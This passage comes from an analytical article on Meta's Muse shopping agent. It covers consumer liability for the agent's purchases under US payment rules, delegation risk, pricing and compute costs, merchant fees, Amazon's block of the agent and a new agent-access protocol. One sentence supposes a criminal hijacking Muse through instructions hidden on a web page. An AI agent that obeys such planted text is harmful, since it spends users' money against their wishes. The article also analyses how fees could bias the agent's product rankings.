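Paul reports that Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does. Those terms govern what a user can claim from Meta, but the user may still be able to recover money from the shop, the bank that issued the card, or Link.

If Muse orders a raincoat and it leaks, the agent's part in the purchase makes little difference. The shop sold a faulty coat, so the parent can ask for a refund just as if they had placed the order themselves.

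According to Meta, Link also covers damaged or lost items, price drops and returns without a fee, and includes a return guarantee. These protections apply only to "eligible purchases", and Meta's announcement doesn't list what is excluded. A coat that arrives intact but leaks may not count as damaged, so the parent might have to rely on the return provisions. The protections come with Link, so they may not apply to a user who pays another way.

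Credit card users also have legal rights under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit. A charge for goods that never arrived, or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, can be a billing error. The customer has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and need not pay the disputed amount while the issuer investigates.

Customers who accept goods and then find them defective have a weaker right. They can withhold whatever they still owe on the card for that purchase, provided they have tried to resolve the problem with the shop. The purchase generally must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of home. That last condition is hard to apply to online purchases, because where a purchase took place depends on state law.

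Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic payments from bank accounts, has no equivalent protection against faulty goods. Debit card users can still ask their bank for a chargeback, which reverses a payment under the card network's own rules. Those rules often also help credit card users who don't meet the federal conditions.

### If Muse chose badly and the user approved

Now suppose the coat is well made but too thin for the weather, and the parent approved it without reading the description. The parent agreed to pay and the shop delivered what it had promised. The payment was therefore authorised and, in most cases, was not a billing error, so a bank has little reason to refund it.

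The parent has to rely mainly on returning the coat. American federal law gives online shoppers no general right to change their minds, so whether the parent can return it depends on the shop's policy and on Link. Link's free returns and return guarantee are probably its most useful protections against a poor choice by Muse. Its price-drop cover would help if the price later fell, but perhaps not if Muse had overlooked a cheaper shop.

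British shoppers are better protected. They can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving the goods without giving a reason, but this does not apply to a hotel room booked for particular dates. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, also reports that Meta's British terms make it responsible for more of Muse's mistakes than its American terms do. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA*, Meta revised the British terms in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which did not say which clauses had changed. Meta can evidently offer Muse while accepting more of the risk, at least where a regulator presses it to.

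It is less clear who should pay if Muse gave the user false information before they approved the payment, such as describing a hotel room as refundable when it isn't. The bank could reasonably treat the payment as authorised because the user approved it. The user might have a better claim against Meta for misleading them, but would have to get past the American terms of service.

In a small 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The case is only partly comparable to a mistake by a customer's own agent. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot against its own policies, but a hotel has no control over what a guest's agent tells the guest.

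### If Muse paid without approval

The Airbnb booking would raise the hardest legal questions. Both federal rules limit people's losses from unauthorised payments, but they were written with thieves, relatives and employees in mind, not software that a customer had asked to shop.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or bank account (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| When a payment is unauthorised | Someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | Someone else made the payment without actual authority, and the account holder got no benefit |
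| Main difficulty for a Muse user | Connecting a card may have given Muse apparent authority | Payments by someone to whom the user gave the card or login generally don't count |
| Most the user can lose | $50 | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that |
| If they report late | Still $50 | No limit on later payments that the bank could have prevented, once 60 days have passed since the statement |

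If the debit card wasn't lost or stolen, a user who reports an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the statement generally owes nothing. The card networks also promise not to hold most customers liable for fraud. Both protections apply only if the payment counts as unauthorised.

A user has a good argument that a purchase they didn't approve is unauthorized. Meta tells people that Muse asks before every purchase, so someone who connects a card has agreed only to purchases they approve. They also gave the card details to Link, which hides them from Muse, so it would be odd to say that they had given Muse the card.

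The bank, however, might treat an order by the customer's own software as the customer's own order, because both definitions require someone other than the customer to have made the payment, and Muse is not a person. If the bank compared Muse to a human helper instead, the customer could fare even worse under Regulation E. The regulation's official commentary makes a customer who lends a debit card to a relative fully liable if the relative spends more than they agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the relative's payments.

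Credit cards are probably safer here, but not by much. An agent has apparent authority when the customer's conduct gives others good reason to believe the agent can act for them. A seller that receives a properly completed order with the customer's name and a working card number may well have believed that Muse could place it. A court could also decide that the approval step should have made the limits on Muse's authority clear. The answer may vary by state because Regulation Z leaves authority largely to state law.

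The customer may also owe the seller money even if the bank refunds the payment. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, but it does not clearly cover mistakes made by their own software. An Airbnb host could therefore argue that the employee's booking was binding.

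The strength of a claim would depend on the details. A user who stayed in the apartment would struggle to call the payment unauthorised, having benefited from it. A Walmart purchase within a spending limit the customer had set would also look authorised, even if the customer never saw that order. But if a criminal had taken control of Muse by hiding instructions on a web page, the payment would look much more like ordinary fraud. Muse's log of its actions could settle many of these disputes if it accurately records what the user saw and approved.

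Until courts or regulators settle these questions, it matters a good deal whether the customer pays by debit or credit card. With a debit card, the money has already left the account when the dispute starts. The bank generally has 10 business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it usually has to put the money back in the meantime. A credit card customer can withhold the disputed amount from the start.

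### How much risk is worth taking

Whether to delegate a purchase depends on how much a mistake would cost, as well as on how likely it is. If delegating saves time worth V dollars, a mistake costs L dollars and the chance of a mistake is p, the average gain is:

gain = V − p × L

The user breaks even when the chance of a mistake equals the value of the time saved divided by the loss from a mistake. Suppose Muse saves the user $10 worth of time on a $200 purchase. If a mistake would cost the whole $200, delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 5% (10 ÷ 200). If the user can return the item and lose only $20, the break-even point rises to 50%.

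Sorting out a mistake also takes time. The table shows the effect of adding $30 for the time spent returning the item or arguing with the bank.

| What a mistake costs | Total loss | Break-even chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The full price | $200 | 5% |
| The full price and $30 of time | $230 | 4.3% |
| A $20 return | $20 | 50% |
| A $20 return and $30 of time | $50 | 20% |

When the direct loss is small, the time spent on returns greatly reduces how many mistakes a shopper can tolerate. If each return took $30 worth of time, a shopper who would otherwise tolerate a mistake in every second purchase could tolerate only one in five. People who dislike losing money more than they like saving time would tolerate even fewer. For someone who minded losses twice as much as equal gains, every percentage in the last column would be half as large.

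The chance p should include only mistakes that Muse adds, since people also buy unsuitable coats for themselves, and it should exclude mistakes that users catch before paying. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 55% of bad requests when they saw a short description and 24% with the best screen. If one in ten of Muse's proposals were bad and users approved them at the same rates, 5.5% of proposals would become bad purchases with the short description and 2.4% with the best screen. On a $200 purchase with no refund, the best screen would make delegating worthwhile, as long as reading it didn't use up too much of the $10 saving.

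Someone could therefore consistently refuse to let Muse book a non-refundable apartment but let it buy a coat from a shop that accepts returns. The surveys suggest that many people already think this way, since they wanted easy returns and a way to undo an agent's actions about as much as they wanted to approve each action. The calculation looks worst for Muse in travel, where agents' orders averaged $509 and many fares and rooms are non-refundable. At that price, a saving of $10 would justify only a 2% chance of losing everything. But planning a trip can take hours, and a traveller who saved $50 worth of time could accept a risk of nearly 10%.

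## Whether users will pay for Muse

A shopper who accepts the risk of using Muse may still not think it is worth $20 a month. On 23 September, after Muse had topped the App Store, PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) said the harder questions were whether people trust it and whether anyone pays for it.

According to the article's summary, Meta launched Muse despite internal concerns about how it handles sensitive data. Amazon blocked Muse, while Shopify, Stripe and others allowed it. Muse costs more to run than a chatbot, but Meta expects most people to use it for free, so a $100 plan and little-tested commissions from merchants have to cover the cost.

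### What users pay

Meta also sells a cheaper plan. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions from heavy users help cover computing costs.

A Muse subscription mainly buys more usage, which Meta measures in tokens, the short pieces of text an AI model reads and writes. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites TechCrunch's report that $20 a month buys 500 million tokens a week and $100 buys 3 billion. Only subscribers can have Muse phone American businesses. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour would need to avoid an hour on hold each month to justify the $20 plan, but many businesses hang up on AI callers.

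People don't need a subscription to shop with Muse. Mark Zuckerberg has said it will stay free for consumers unless they want more tokens or more advanced models, so someone who shops with it occasionally has little reason to pay.

Meta does not appear to have published how many subscribers Muse has. Most people who use an app with a free version never pay for it, and many of Muse's users hardly use it. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week.

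Suppose 5% of the first 10 million users took the $20 plan. That may be optimistic, because these 500,000 people would equal a fifth of Muse's daily users in October. They would pay Meta $120 million a year, or $12 for each of the 10 million users. Meta earned $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter, or $120 million about every four hours.

Cheaper plans might attract more subscribers, but Meta may not be planning any. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported prices of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month for India, close to the American prices, although Indian incomes are far lower. Meta has not confirmed the Indian prices.

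### What Muse costs to run

An agent uses far more computing power than a chatbot because it works in many small steps and rereads much of its earlier work at each one. Meta doesn't publish what this costs, but the prices it charges developers for AI models sold under the Muse name give a rough idea.

Suppose Muse takes 200 steps to find and buy a raincoat. At each step, the model rereads 95,000 tokens, reads 4,000 new ones from a web page and writes 1,000. The whole task uses 20 million tokens, so the $20 plan would cover 25 such tasks a week. At developer prices, the cost is:

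cost = 200 × (95,000 × reread price + 4,000 × new price + 1,000 × writing price) ÷ 1,000,000

All prices are per million tokens. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* lists Muse Ember, a cheap model for repeated tasks, at $0.004 for reread tokens, $0.10 for new ones and $0.50 for written ones. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Muse Wonder, a model for complex tasks, at $0.20, $4 and $20 for the same three types. It also lists Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 for new tokens and $4.25 for written ones, but gives no price for reread tokens, so the Spark figures below are minimums.

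| Model | One task | A month's full allowance, $20 plan | A month's full allowance, $100 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.26 | $28 | $166 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | at least $1.85 | at least $200 | at least $1,200 |
| Muse Wonder | $11 | $1,190 | $7,150 |

At the prices Meta charges developers, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost more than they paid, even with the cheapest model. Meta's own costs are presumably lower, most subscribers won't use their full allowance, and Meta may count "Muse tokens" differently from developers' tokens. But the heaviest users could easily lose Meta money, and so could the many free users who ask for long searches and buy nothing.

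Meta usually builds a large audience first and makes money from it later. An analyst asked on the October earnings call whether that could work for a product this expensive. Zuckerberg replied that Meta would start charging "somewhat sooner" than usual, according to Sunny K S's *Meta's Muse AI*. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that he also plans to make Muse use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year, and hopes for high profits within several years.

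Meta has other income, but it is spending heavily. Osmonbekov reports that it spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other long-term assets in the third quarter, and that its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. Muse accounts for only part of that spending.

### A fee on sellers

Meta's main alternative to charging users is to charge sellers a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Zuckerberg said on the call that Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user. He expects Muse to earn more per user over time because people already buy so much through it.

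Meta does not appear to have published the size of the fee. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*, found no figure in early October, and reports of the earnings call give none either. For any rate, the income from one user is:

yearly income = fee rate × average purchase × purchases per year

Assuming Meta takes 3% of each purchase, it would earn $6 on a $200 purchase. To earn $300 a year from one person, it would need 50 such purchases, or $10,000 of spending. The table shows how much the required spending depends on the rate.

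| Fee rate | Fee on a $200 purchase | Purchases needed for $300 | Spending needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 | 150 | $30,000 |
| 3% | $6 | 50 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $10 | 30 | $6,000 |
| 10% | $20 | 15 | $3,000 |

$10,000 a year is a lot to spend through one agent. Adobe's total for Black Friday to Cyber Monday comes to roughly $155 per American adult, and $10,000 is about 65 times that. Booking flights and hotels through Muse would help a user reach $10,000, since a family can spend thousands of dollars on one holiday.

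Current spending is far below that level. Stripe recorded $20 million of orders from all AI agents over those four days, and a 3% fee on them would have come to $600,000. Even if Muse had placed every order, that would be about five cents for each of its 11 million users. If they spent at the same rate all year, Meta would earn about $5 per user. Purchases outside Stripe would add to this, but average spending would have to rise about 60-fold for a 3% fee to bring in $300 per user.

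Zuckerberg may still be right about the long run, because Muse is three months old and spending through agents is growing fast. Meta could also charge more than 3%. But he seems to be counting on Muse's users to buy much more of what they need through it, not just the occasional expensive item.

The fee also has to cover searches that don't lead to a sale. On Muse Spark 1.3, a raincoat search would cost at least $1.85 at developer prices, so a $6 fee would cover at most three searches. If only one search in ten led to a purchase, Meta would lose money on shopping. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the minimum to about 19 cents, so the fee could cover around 30 searches.

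Users may end up paying part of the fee. A seller that owes Meta $6 on a $200 sale can accept a smaller profit or raise its prices. If it raises them for everyone, people who never use Muse will pay more too.

### Paying for Muse and trusting it to pay

Someone can pay for Muse without trusting it to buy anything. A user might subscribe so that Muse will deal with phone queues and sort email, but never connect a card for shopping. That user would pay Meta $240 a year, as much as Meta would earn from a 3% fee on $8,000 of purchases. Another user might trust Muse completely, use the free version and buy one $200 flight a year, which would earn Meta $6 at the same rate.

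The survey in Sataua's article measured people's reluctance to let an AI spend their money, so it is poor evidence of how many would subscribe. Subscriber numbers would be equally poor evidence of whether people trust Muse with their money. People who trust it might not subscribe, for example, if the free version is good enough for them.

Meta expects most users to pay nothing, so its income depends heavily on whether they trust Muse to buy things for them. A subscription company could do well even if its customers only wanted advice, but Meta gets no merchant fee from a free user who buys nothing.

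How Meta defines a sale that Muse helped with could therefore matter as much as the rate. According to Sunny K S, Zuckerberg spoke of earning fees on transactions that Muse "helps facilitate". If that covers only purchases where Muse makes the payment, Meta needs people to accept the third level of delegation, where the agent pays after the user approves. If it also covers products that Muse recommended and shoppers bought themselves, Meta could make money from the many people who want advice but don't want an AI to buy for them. Sellers would probably resist paying fees on those sales, since they couldn't easily tell whether the customer would have come anyway.

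### Whether the fee could bias Muse's choices

A merchant fee could give Meta a reason to send its users to a worse shop. Suppose one shop sells a raincoat for $100 and pays Meta nothing, while another sells the same coat for $103 and pays Meta 3% of the price. If Muse picks the second shop, the parent pays $3 more and Meta gains $3.09. The parent would probably approve the purchase without noticing the difference.

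Charging every seller the same rate would remove much, but not all, of this incentive. Some shops might pay nothing because they had no agreement with Meta, and with a percentage fee, Meta would earn more from expensive products. At 3%, it would make $1.50 more from a $200 coat than from a $150 one, which adds up over millions of sales.

Meta has said that Muse carries no advertising and has promised not to share users' conversations with its ad systems. Neither statement covers merchant fees, and Meta does not appear to have promised that these fees won't affect which products Muse recommends or in what order.

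Some evidence of how Muse ranks products comes from Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands. The company says it found Muse's shopping instructions in the agent's system files on 25 September, before Meta had announced a fee rate. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first instruction is to save the shopper money. But the file also calls it "imperative" to fill the first five places with products from well-known sellers, and it tells Muse to discard products priced far above or below the normal range.

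These rules could protect shoppers from fake shops and implausible bargains, but they could also hide a genuine bargain at a small, little-known shop. Muse checks at most three merchants' websites by default, so it may miss the cheapest seller anyway. A shopper could pay too much because of these rules even if Meta earned nothing from the sale.

Profound also tested Muse with 50 prompts about one product category. For a typical prompt, Meta's catalogue returned about 60 products and Muse's web search found four. Of the six products Muse showed the user, four usually came from the web and two from the catalogue. Muse was therefore far more likely to show a given product from the web results than one from the catalogue results.

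This is mildly reassuring, since a company intent on steering shoppers would probably favour its own catalogue. But the test used a single account, and Profound calls it small and exploratory. The catalogue's products are also the only ones shoppers can buy without leaving the chat, which may draw shoppers to them however Muse ranks them. The test can't show what Muse will do once some sellers pay Meta and others don't.

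Meta may have a way to make money from Muse without charging fees or showing ads in it. Abdullah Al Rezwan, who writes the business newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that Meta can still use Muse's visits to shops' websites to inform the ads it shows on Facebook and Instagram. He discloses that his investments may influence his view. If he is right, Meta could afford a low merchant fee, but it would gain another reason to send Muse to shops that buy its ads. PYMNTS's *Meta Puts All Its AI Eggs in the Muse Basket* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg sees Muse as a foundation for advertising as well as shopping.

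A fee would also give Meta a reason to make approval quick. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most informative screen lowered approvals of good requests by six percentage points. If shoppers behaved the same way, Meta would lose 60 sales for every 1,000 good purchases that Muse proposed, or $360 in fees at $6 each. The screen also stopped many bad requests, so users would make fewer mistakes and Meta would collect even less in fees. Refunding the fee on returned goods would weaken this incentive, because Meta would lose the fee when a careless approval ended in a return.

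## What this means for shops and payment companies

Meta can collect a merchant fee only if shops allow Muse and shoppers pay through it. OpenAI tried something similar with Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT, but closed it in 2026. PYMNTS concluded, correctly, that signing up merchants doesn't mean people will buy through an agent. But reluctance to buy through an AI is only one of several possible reasons Instant Checkout failed.

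### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States in September 2025, starting with sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. ChatGPT showed a "Buy" button next to some products, and the shopper confirmed the address and payment in the chat. At launch, people could buy only one item at a time. OpenAI charged sellers a fee and planned to add more than a million shops that use Shopify.

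Walmart joined OpenAI's ChatGPT checkout in November with about 200,000 products. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were roughly a third as likely to complete a purchase in ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website. A senior Walmart official called the in-chat experience unsatisfying, and by late March Walmart had ended the trial.

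OpenAI closed Instant Checkout entirely and turned to helping people discover companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Walmart appears to have published how many orders the feature brought in.

Both groups in Walmart's comparison had presumably found the product through ChatGPT, so distrust of its advice is unlikely to explain the gap. A shortage of merchants or products doesn't explain it either, because that would reduce total sales but not the share of people who buy a product they have found. Shoppers also chose the product and pressed the button themselves, so they delegated less than Muse's users do.

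The most likely causes are reluctance to pay in a chat and problems with the checkout itself. Someone who needs shampoo, batteries and cereal wants them in one delivery, which is awkward if each item is a separate order. Walmart's website also has the customer's address, past orders and half-filled basket. But shoppers weren't randomly assigned to the two routes, so the people who clicked through may already have been more eager to buy.

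Walmart seems to have blamed the checkout. It kept selling through ChatGPT, but with its own shopping assistant, Sparky, built in. Customers log in to their Walmart accounts, keep one basket across both services and pay in Walmart's system. But Walmart has other reasons to want customers in its own checkout, so its decision isn't neutral evidence that the checkout was at fault.

An order may also fail if the listed price or stock is wrong, even when the shopper is willing to buy. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reported in September that tests by QAwerk, a software-testing company, found checkouts, product data and refunds unready for agents. QAwerk benefits if shops think they need more testing. Jarboe also reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify had risen 15-fold, probably from a very low base, so these faults didn't prevent fast growth.

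OpenAI tried again in November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets some American subscribers link a credit card to an AI agent and approve purchases with a biometric check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI evidently thinks people may still come to pay through an AI, even after Instant Checkout.

### Why Amazon blocked Muse

Amazon asked Meta to take its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking the agent. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse's users saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the terms they had agreed to. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

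Amazon also complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, and that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It accused Muse of scraping account data and of showing people products without regard to their shopping history. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, adds that Muse can open a customer's account pages and past orders if the customer asks.

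Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block, but it had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Both companies could be right, since Meta may store a password securely without showing it to the AI. Deutscher notes that Meta itself could in theory access the data in users' virtual machines, and that it was testing a version that would prevent this.

Amazon's strongest complaint is probably the one about identification, since a shop can't set sensible rules for agents if it can't tell them from people. Its complaint about shopping history is weaker, because someone who asks Muse to compare raincoats may be glad to see some that Amazon wouldn't have recommended.

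Amazon also has money at stake, because shopping agents could skip its ads. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue. Agents can hardly have reduced that so far, since the $20 million that Stripe's agents spent over the whole Black Friday weekend is about what Amazon earns from ads in two and a half hours. Amazon must be more worried about what happens if agents become common.

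Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" of the internet rather than its back end. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million people used Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in a year. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes "Buy for Me", an agent Amazon has tested that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app. If agents should respect a seller's wishes, Amazon's agents should also respect the wishes of the retailers they buy from.

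Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop for its users, in a similar dispute. An appeals court ruled against Amazon in August, but Deutscher reports that the ruling didn't stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. The day after it blocked Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

By late November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss letting Muse back in. Herrera's sources said the main issues included advertising and how Muse would handle search results. They also said both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

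Amazon's block on outside agents can explain only a small part of why agents place so few orders. Amazon handles roughly 40% of American online shopping. If it kept out every outside agent, and shoppers were equally keen to use agents everywhere, admitting them would raise the number of agent orders by about two-thirds (100 ÷ 60), from one order in 6,150 to one in 3,700. The block could matter more than this, because people who buy nearly everything from Amazon have little reason to set up Muse for shopping. But even a tenfold increase would give agents only one order in 615. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from shoppers, though many of them have simply never tried an agent, rather than deciding against using one.

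### Companies that let Muse in

Payment companies have been much more welcoming than Amazon. Two days after the block began, PayPal announced that Muse's users would be able to check out at PayPal merchants worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026). Stripe had supplied Muse's main wallet from the start.

Payment companies are in a simpler position than shops. PayPal and Stripe earn money when a payment goes through, no matter who chose the product, and they have little shop advertising to protect. Staying out would also be risky, because PayPal earns nothing from an order that Muse pays for through Stripe's wallet. The main drawback is that they may face more disputes over purchases that customers say they never approved, and the law on such disputes is still unsettled.

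Shopify opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to agents that use a web browser, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reported on 28 September. Shopify benefits when its merchants sell more, but the merchants are the ones who might lose customers to Muse, so its decision doesn't show that they all wanted agents. PYMNTS lists Ticketmaster among the companies that give Muse access, but the terms don't appear to be public.

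Other retailers are still deciding whether and how to admit agents, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Walmart now gives Muse its own profile with a spending limit. EconoTimes' *AI Shopping Tools Move Toward Checkout as Retailers Guard Data and Ads* (2026) reported earlier in November that Walmart planned such profiles. Walmart also sells ads, but it is much smaller than Amazon online and may gain more by winning orders from people whose agent can't shop at Amazon.

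### The Personal Agent Protocol

Most shops must now either block an agent or let it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could. The official site of the Personal Agent Protocol presents the protocol as a way to give agents limited access instead. Meta announced the protocol on 6 October with Sierra, a start-up that makes AI agents for customer service. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are helping to develop it.

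If a shop adopted the protocol, Muse could buy the parent's raincoat roughly as follows:

1. Muse reads a file on the shop's website that lists the ways an agent can connect.
2. Without signing in, Muse asks whether the coat is in stock and whether the parent can return it.
3. If Muse needs the parent's account, the parent signs in on the shop's own page and chooses whether Muse may only view the account or also make changes.
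4. Muse places the order through the shop's web pages, a direct data connection or the shop's own AI agent. The shop knows throughout that it is dealing with Muse.

Either the parent or the shop can withdraw Muse's access. If the two agents talk to each other, or a person joins in, each side has to say whether a person or an AI is speaking.

The protocol would address Amazon's complaint about identification. It would only partly address the one about passwords, because a shop can still choose to let agents sign in with them. It would also let Muse check facts with the seller, such as whether a hotel room is refundable, instead of guessing from a web page. But it doesn't settle who gets the advertising money or how Muse ranks products, the issues holding up a deal with Amazon.

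It also adds little protection against unwanted spending. Payments are only a possible extension, and customers can choose only between read-only access and permission to make changes. poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, says the first draft appeared on 9 October and that finer limits are planned. Until then, someone who wants Muse to spend no more than $50 has to rely on the approval step or on a limit the shop provides.

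The protocol will be most useful if many agents support it, since a small shop can't easily maintain a different system for each one. According to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when Meta and Sierra announced the protocol, even though Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI. Google has announced its own commerce protocol.

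### How a shop could lose its customers

A shop that sells directly to customers can see what they look at, suggest boots to go with a raincoat, and email them when the winter coats arrive. If Muse buys the raincoat, the shop may learn little more than the name and address on the order. The next time the customer needs a coat, they may ask Muse again, and Muse may choose another shop. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that a business could become "a fulfilment endpoint while the agent owns the customer relationship".

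Suppose a shop makes $20 on each order, and a customer who comes directly places five orders over the years, for a total of $100. If Meta charged a $6 fee per order and Muse's customers never returned, the shop would make $14 from each of them. It would gain that $14 on each customer it wouldn't otherwise have reached, but lose $86 on each one who would have come directly. The shop would make more money overall only if more than 86% of its Muse customers were people it wouldn't otherwise have reached.

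If Muse's customers also placed five orders, each would be worth $70. The shop would gain $70 from a new customer and lose $30 on one who would have come anyway, so it would benefit as long as more than 30% of the customers Muse sent were new. A little-known shop that finds most of its customers through Muse could do well, while a famous one with loyal customers could lose a lot.

Neely is also concerned that a company that sees people's dealings with many shops learns things about demand that no single shop can. It could use that knowledge for targeted advertising, Meta's main business. According to Osmonbekov, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, acknowledged on the October earnings call that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses wary of giving up their customer relationships. Li expects more of them to join once agents have shown that they can operate safely, but a shop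 could still lose its regular customers to an agent that never makes a mistake.

### Whether the reluctance will last

People may keep asking AI for advice but pay for things themselves. In the surveys, people were less willing to use agents that had more freedom, and some said nothing would reassure them. Walmart's trial also fits this view, since people were more likely to buy after leaving the chat. According to Herrera, Jassy told investors in October that few people bought through outside agents because using one was "still not great" and no easier than going straight to a shop.

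Jassy is right that few people buy through shopping agents, though Amazon's block is one reason. But agents that are inconvenient today could improve, so low use now is weak evidence that people will stay reluctant. Agents could also grow a lot without most people using them. In Consumer Reports' survey, 24% of people were comfortable with automatic routine purchases. If only that group used agents, and only for a tenth of their orders, agents would place 2.4% of all orders, 150 times the 0.016% reported for Black Friday.

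Online shopping spread while many people were still uneasy about giving out their card numbers. According to Pew Research Center, 22% of Americans had bought something online in 2000, compared with 79% by 2016. In a 2007 Pew survey, 75% of American internet users disliked giving out their card number or personal information online, yet 66% had bought something there, so at least 41% must have done both. Others expect reluctance to let Muse spend money to fade with use, as they say it did with online shopping, but that earlier unease lasted much longer than they suggest.

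People may similarly start paying through agents while still saying in surveys that they dislike the idea. But adoption could be slow. Online sales made up under 1% of American retail in 2000 and took until about 2019 to reach 10%, according to the Census Bureau. Online shops also gave people a strong reason to overcome their doubts, because they sold things local shops didn't have, while an agent mostly saves time on purchases people can already make themselves.

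Shopping by voice is a less encouraging precedent. In 2018, The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Amazon's Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that roughly 90% of those who tried it didn't do it again. They may just have found it easier to shop on a screen, where they could see what they were buying. Few of them were probably afraid of Alexa, since they had chosen to put it in their homes.

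Webster (2026) argues in *Agentic Commerce Needs Its Febreze Moment* that the industry is selling the technology instead of the reward. Febreze, an odour remover, had a similar problem and flopped until its maker began advertising the reward. If Webster is right, reassuring people about security will achieve less than showing them what they would gain.

People may delegate some purchases long before others, starting with routine goods such as detergent. The surveys give this some support. Most of the likely users in YouGov's survey would let an agent spend only small sums without authorisation, and subscriptions were the most popular category for purchases without approval in Croud's survey. But the differences between categories were small, and shops can already send detergent every month by subscription, without an AI.

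Agents' actual orders suggest the opposite, averaging $237 in Forter's data, with only 26% under $50. Retail analyst Neil Saunders told CBS News that people will hand over cumbersome tasks, such as comparing deals across sites. His prediction fits the orders better, since finding a flight or a good pair of headphones takes far more work than reordering detergent.

The surveys and the order data may both be accurate but reflect different levels of delegation. People who approve each purchase have little to fear from a large one, so they use Muse where it saves the most work. If they let an agent pay without asking, they will probably start with cheap things they have bought before. This view fits the evidence best of the three, but nobody has yet published enough data on unsupervised purchases to test whether people will start with cheap, familiar items.

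### Forecasts and actual orders

Herrera cites a 2025 forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that agentic shopping could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of American online spending in 2030. The table compares it with other quoted figures on AI and shopping.

| Figure | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030 | American online spending through agentic shopping | 10–20% |
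| Ndidi Oteh's forecast for 2027 | American purchases made by agents | 10% |
| National Retail Federation's November 2026 survey | Holiday shoppers who planned to use AI in some way to help them buy | About 50% |
| Estimate from Stripe's data, Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 | Spending on orders placed by agents | About 0.05% |
| Manic's report on Black Friday 2026 | Orders placed by agents | 0.016% |

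Agents' share of spending would have to grow 200-fold to 400-fold from 0.05% to reach Morgan Stanley's range, which means roughly quadrupling every year for four years. Few products keep growing that fast once millions of people use them.

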